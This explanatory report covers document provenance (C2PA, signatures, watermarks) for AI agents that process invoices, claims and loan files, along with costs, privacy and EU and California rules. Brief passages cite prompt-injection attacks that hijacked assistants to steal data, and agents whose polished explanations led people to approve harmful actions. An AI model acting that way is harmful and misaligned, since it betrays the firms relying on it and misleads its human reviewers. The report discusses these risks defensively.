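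In June, Digimarc (2026) announced versions of its service for five agent platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. It said the service looks for watermarks and links to provenance records as well as a signature, and returns "an actionable trust verdict rather than a binary pass or fail". This would address the problem that an agent may receive only the word "valid". But the announcement doesn't list the possible verdicts or say what an agent should do with each, and it gives no test results. Digimarc's *Agentic Trust*, a product page from around the time of the first announcement, describes the company as still "creating a solution".

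Other offerings focus more on what an organisation or its agents produce. DigiCert (2026), which issues certificates, sells a service for signing and verifying content with C2PA. According to *AI Identity* (2026), C2PA contributes to agent identity by linking an agent to its output. That link could help a retailer that receives an invoice written by the joinery's agent, but it doesn't specify how the retailer's agent should respond.

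The security organisation OWASP lists the ten main risks for AI agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The list puts hijacking of an agent's goals first and mentions hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into tools for stealing data. Neither "artifact integrity" nor "audit non-repudiation" (records that nobody can later deny) is one of the ten entries, although Digimarc's May announcement cited the list as identifying both among the main risks. Related measures do appear among the controls that vendors derive from the list.

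LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, one such set of controls, calls for treating uploaded documents as untrusted, requiring human approval for transfers and having an independent program check an agent's planned actions. These controls fit the research well, but the accompanying tests can be shallow. One test for Anthropic's managed agents checks only whether the agent's instructions tell it to treat inputs as untrusted, not whether it does so. Another checks for safeguards on what tools return, and it always fails because, according to LatticeFlow, the platform doesn't support adding them.

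None of these products or controls has a published trial on invoices, claims or loan files. The closest thing to an overview of the research is *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 71 works on recording what agents read and do and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from evidence to action. The review is about agents' own records, so it could have missed a trial of document signatures, but a search for such a trial also found none.

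### What it costs to hold an invoice

Without a trial, the retailer has to estimate how many honest suppliers its rules would delay. Suppose that confirming an account by telephone takes ten minutes, costs €5 in wages and always exposes a false account number. For the joinery's €18,400 invoice, the call is worth making if the chance of fraud is above about 0.03%. For a €60 invoice, the chance would have to be above about 8%. If the retailer holds every unsigned invoice, whatever the amount, it will delay nearly all invoices when few suppliers sign them.

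This calculation leaves out the cost to the supplier. A small firm waiting for €18,400 may be unable to pay its own bills, and it can't prevent a delay caused by a detector's false alarm or somebody else's false warning. There seem to be no published figures on what such delays cost or how often agents cause them.

Passing doubtful invoices to a person doesn't solve the problem, because people do no better than guessing at spotting small AI edits. A clerk who receives a page marked "suspicious" may have little to add. Detectors can also produce more false alarms than real ones, which gives clerks less time to check each alarm and a reason to stop taking them seriously.

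The agent's own explanation may mislead the person reviewing an action. In OWASP's list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues include cases where "confident, polished explanations" led people to approve harmful actions. LatticeFlow's controls therefore call for plain-language risk summaries written by something other than the model. For the joinery's invoice, such a summary could give the account number on the invoice (9052), the account number in the supplier record (4417) and the phone number from that record. The clerk could then phone the supplier without having to judge how the invoice looks.

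## What keeps organisations from signing and checking documents?

The joinery would have to pay for signing its invoices, but the retailer would get most of the protection. The retailer has little reason to buy software that checks signatures until more of its suppliers sign. New rules in the EU and California do little to solve this problem, because they require AI companies to label their systems' output but don't require suppliers to sign the documents they send. Nobody seems to have published the share of invoices, bank statements or certificates that have a digital signature or Content Credentials.

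### Who pays and who benefits

To sign its invoices, the joinery needs a certificate, software that supports signing, and somebody to look after the keys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published in December 2025, warns that such a system costs money to set up, run and maintain. It also says that most organisations will have to change their business processes, and that anything they install now may soon be obsolete. The guide is about material for the public, such as announcements, but signing invoices involves much the same work, and in both cases the organisation that signs pays for the system while somebody else does the checking.

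The joinery does have something to gain from signing. If the retailer pays a thief, the joinery may wait months for its €18,400 while the two firms argue over who bears the loss. The NSA and partner agencies point out that when someone consistently signs their media, other people find it harder to pass off a fake as theirs. But signing protects the joinery in this way only if its customers check the signatures.

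The retailer's cost per check depends heavily on how many of its other suppliers sign their invoices. Suppose the checking software costs €2,000 a year, however many documents it checks. If 20 of the retailer's 1,010 invoices are signed, each check costs €100. If 808 are signed, each costs about €2.50. Customers have more reason to check when more suppliers sign, and suppliers have more reason to sign when more customers check, but neither side gains much by going first.

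Two firms that often deal with each other can avoid some of this. If the joinery agrees to sign every invoice, the retailer can treat a missing signature as a warning even if no other supplier signs. A large customer could make signing a condition of the contract, although a small supplier might then have to meet different requirements for each customer.

### How many documents have signatures?

The available figures count organisations instead of documents. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates at the end of July 2026. In January 2025, the NSA and its partners counted just over 200 members, so membership has more than doubled in 18 months. This shows growing interest, but a member may make cameras, publish news or simply want to follow the specification, so membership doesn't show that an organisation attaches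 manifests to documents such as invoices.

There is even less information about ordinary PDF signatures. TrustPaper notes that most certificates are unsigned but gives no percentage. The retailer would learn more by counting the signatures in its own past invoices.

### Keys, certificates and long-lived records

The joinery could make its own key and certificate at almost no cost, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the NCSC warn that organisations which "self-sign" their records are unlikely to gain much trust. They suggest using outside operators or auditors. The joinery would then have to renew its certificate, control which employees can sign, and act quickly if somebody steals the key. It could leave all this to its invoicing company, but then the signature may be in that company's name.

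Software companies also have to do work to support C2PA. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 report by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, draws on interviews with people who had worked with C2PA. Engineers who had added it to their products said that this took considerable effort and that someone had to commit to maintaining it for years. They also said it was less useful because it wasn't widely adopted, which is the same problem the retailer has.

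Some records also last longer than the systems that protect them. A lender may need to show in 2051 that a payslip from 2026 was genuine. The two cyber security centres caution that certificates and timestamps may not last more than 25 years, partly because the companies that issue them close. Spreading the records across several independent stores could help, but the centres describe this technology as expensive and at an early stage. PAdES allows new timestamps, but somebody has to keep adding them.

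Signature expiry is a bigger obstacle for a mortgage file than for the joinery's invoice. The invoice's signature only has to be valid on the day the retailer's agent decides whether to pay, so later expiry affects the auditor but not the payment.

### Old software, small suppliers and foreign certificates

C2PA (2024) assessed the harms its own specification might cause. It acknowledges that people with older devices could be left out, that makers of small or open-source tools may struggle to get onto the trust list, and that some people may not be able to afford C2PA-enabled software. It responds that the specification is open and that programmers can build on existing code for many kinds of device. It also planned guidance on simple versions for older systems. This is more useful to the company that makes the joinery's invoicing program than to the joinery, which has to wait for an update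 or change programs.

The assessment also considers whether buyers might pay more for pictures or news with Content Credentials, which would disadvantage people who can't use the tools. An accounts department could have a similar effect if it paid signed invoices at once and held the rest until it had checked them by telephone. The smallest suppliers would probably wait longest for their money.

"Durable" Content Credentials add a watermark and a fingerprint to the signed record. The NSA and its partners mention experiments in which these helped to recover the credentials of printed pictures. This would probably work less well for suppliers' printed invoices.

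Signatures from abroad are a further problem because the EU, C2PA and the makers of PDF viewers keep separate lists of whom to trust. A foreign supplier may have a good certificate that the retailer's software doesn't recognise. The World Privacy Forum describes a similar difficulty in an election-monitoring mission that tested C2PA. A researcher who described the mission said that warnings of "unknown" origin, caused by certificates missing from the list, would confuse people and make them distrust the pictures. An agent that treats "unknown signer" as "probably forged" would likewise distrust an honest foreign supplier.

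### Software that strips out the record

Even when an issuer adds Content Credentials, other software may remove them before the file arrives. The clearest recent evidence comes from X, the social network. In *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild*, Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected pictures posted there from 21 to 26 April, the first six days after OpenAI released its image model. They started with 27,662 image records and classed 10,217 as the model's work, either because the poster said so or because X showed a "Made with AI" badge.

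The researchers had hoped to use Content Credentials to identify pictures whose authors hadn't mentioned the model, but couldn't because X removes all embedded metadata from uploaded pictures. Every image they downloaded was a plain JPEG with no manifest, camera details or other record. About 76% of the 10,217 pictures also had dimensions that the model doesn't produce, which suggests that X had resized them. A resized picture no longer matches its hard binding, so the manifest would have failed validation even if X had kept it.

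X's own badge replaced only part of the lost information. The researchers looked for it on about 21,500 posts whose wording left the picture's origin unclear, and found it on 53.7% of those that loaded. They didn't treat a missing badge as evidence that a picture wasn't made with AI, since people can opt out of the badge. The badge is also part of the web page, so someone who saved a picture from X and sent it to an insurer would send it without the badge.

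The study doesn't describe uploading a picture with a known manifest and comparing it with the uploaded copy, so it can't show how many pictures originally had a manifest. It also gives two different counts, 5,467 and 4,187, for the pictures confirmed from the wording of posts. Neither problem weakens the finding about metadata much, because the researchers found none. The first two authors are from Scam AI, which has an interest in showing that other evidence disappears.

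Email, by contrast, normally delivers an attachment unchanged, so a signed PDF from the joinery should arrive with its signature intact. An insurer's claims app is more like X if it shrinks photographs to save storage or display them faster. The World Privacy Forum reports that one large content delivery network, a company that stores and delivers images for other firms' websites, always discards existing Content Credentials when a customer has the network's C2PA setting turned off. An insurer using such a service could lose every manifest its customers send without choosing to. There seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens in business systems.

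C2PA suggests using online repositories to recover lost manifests, but the World Privacy Forum notes that it is still unclear who would run them, who would control the stored fingerprints, and what it would cost.

### Privacy and exclusion

Privacy researchers' objections mostly concern people with good reason to hide their identity. In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS launched a report on the subject with seven scenarios of misuse. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one about a documentary filmmaker. Her editing software asks for her name when she installs it, then attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she tries to send a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, her name goes with it.

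WITNESS also describes less obvious risks. A government could require people to attach their identity before they publish. Someone could combine times, places and device details from many files to work out who made them, even if no single file identified that person. Checking a file may also leave a record on somebody's server of who checked it and when. WITNESS supports provenance technology in principle and wants these risks dealt with while companies are still building it.

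McCollum, a doctoral researcher who worked on this during a placement at the security company NCC Group, compared the WITNESS research with the security study from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Both concluded, by different routes, that even if a camera uses a new certificate for every photograph, the versions of the editing tools and the order of the edits can still link the pictures to one device. WITNESS worries about profiles that build up over years, but the security study found that manifests can stop validating within a year, which limits how far back a reliable profile could go. This limit gives only partial protection, because people can still read the information in a manifest that no longer validates.

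C2PA addresses these concerns mainly through the specification's design. Using it is optional, it requires no personal information, and since version 2.0 its core assertions can't explicitly identify a person. Creators can remove some details later, and C2PA recommends that software show them what it will record and ask for their consent. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores further protections, including ways to sign under a pseudonym or with full anonymity. For example, a photographer might prove a connection to a news agency without the agency being able to tell which photographer signed.

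These answers are more convincing for the specification than for the products built on it because, as the World Privacy Forum notes, C2PA can't force software makers to follow its guidance. Redaction has limits too, because the label on a removed detail may remain and show what kind of information it was. An opt-in design also does little for someone whose government, employer or customer requires them to use it. The filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario, for example, used C2PA software because her distributors required it.

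The joinery has little reason to stay anonymous on its invoice, since it wants the retailer to know who sent it and has printed its name at the top. The objections matter more for other documents that agents read. A policyholder's photograph of a burst pipe could include the location of their home, and a sick-leave certificate contains health information that nobody should upload to a public checking website. Even the joinery's invoice could reveal another customer's prices, if the joinery used that customer's invoice as a template and the new file included a thumbnail of it.

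Fairness and security also conflict, because signatures protect the retailer best if it treats unsigned files as suspicious. The NSA and its partners advise that missing provenance information shouldn't automatically lower trust, because people may leave it out for privacy, commercial secrecy or technical reasons. They expect the public to become suspicious of unsigned media anyway if signing becomes common. The retailer can follow the advice and still get some protection by treating unsigned files as suspicious only when they come from suppliers that have agreed to sign.

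### What governments recommend

The January 2025 sheet came from the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada and Britain. It acknowledges that Content Credentials are still developing, but says this "should not deter organizations from preparing and getting started now". It favours durable Content Credentials and recommends combining provenance with detection, education and legislation. It describes the technology as most mature for images and least tested for text, so the technology is a poor fit for invoices.

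The Canadian and British centres were more cautious in their own guide eleven months later. They advise an organisation to decide first whether provenance is the right solution to its problem, since other measures may give a better return. If it goes ahead, it could run a trial or protect only its most important content, and choose a design that can incorporate newer technology. This may not be a change of mind, since the two documents have different purposes.

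Neither document covers a company checking files from its suppliers. The later guide separates public content from internal records, and describes existing logs and version histories as mature and adequate for internal records. The joinery's invoice fits neither category. It is private, but the retailer, an outside firm, has to check it, and the joinery's internal logs don't help the retailer do that.

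In deployment guidance published in July 2026, C2PA advises businesses to work out whether they produce or validate Content Credentials, choose tools that preserve the credentials by default, and verify what they receive. This advice comes from the standard's promoter, though.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so that they could adapt without disruption. That period has ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

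The duty is narrower than it may sound. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that providers can use watermarks, metadata or other techniques, and don't have to keep a full history of where a file came from and how it changed. A mark that means only "AI made this" could be enough. The guidelines would probably apply to the retailer's documents as follows:

| Document or output | Must the AI provider mark it? | Reason |
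|---|---|---|
| An invoice from an ordinary accounting program | No | No AI generated it |
| A fabricated invoice from an image generator | Yes | It is a synthetic image |
| A real invoice on which an AI tool changed 4417 to 9052 | Yes | The edit changes the meaning |
| The same change in an ordinary editing program | No | No AI was involved |
| A real invoice on which AI corrected the spelling | No | This is standard editing |
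| An honest invoice that the joinery's AI agent wrote for a person to read | Yes | It is AI-generated text |
| A message between two companies' agents that no person sees | No | It passes only between machines |

An exemption for business use won't often apply to invoices, because it covers only strictly technical output that stays inside the company. The retailer will therefore receive some honest invoices with AI marks. It will also receive some forged invoices without them, because a forger may remove the mark or use a tool whose maker ignores the law.

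Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. The Commission wants them to use common tools that anyone can run, ideally on their own device. The retailer could then check an invoice without uploading it to an outside website. Until such tools exist for watermarks, a provider may use its own detector for a limited time, provided it works with other providers' detectors.

A separate duty in Article 50(4) covers people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the Commission's draft guidelines excluded private messages and internal documents, so this duty seems unlikely to cover an emailed invoice.

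California's AI transparency law follows the same approach. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, the law takes effect in August 2026 and requires AI-generated content to carry both visible and hidden disclosures that are, as far as is technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Microsoft's researchers warn that some legal requirements of this kind are impossible to meet, because amateurs can remove visible watermarks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. They want lawmakers to raise their expectations gradually as the technology improves.

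Neither law requires the joinery to sign an invoice, or the retailer to check one. Apart from the electronic invoicing mandates, the EU's VAT Directive comes closer to a duty to authenticate. Article 233 requires businesses to ensure that an invoice's origin is authentic and its content intact, from the day of issue until the end of the storage period. Each business can choose how to do this, for example with a digital signature or with ordinary controls that link the invoice to a real delivery. The retailer could use those controls to match the joinery's invoice to its order and the forty doors in its warehouse, and still send the money to 9052.
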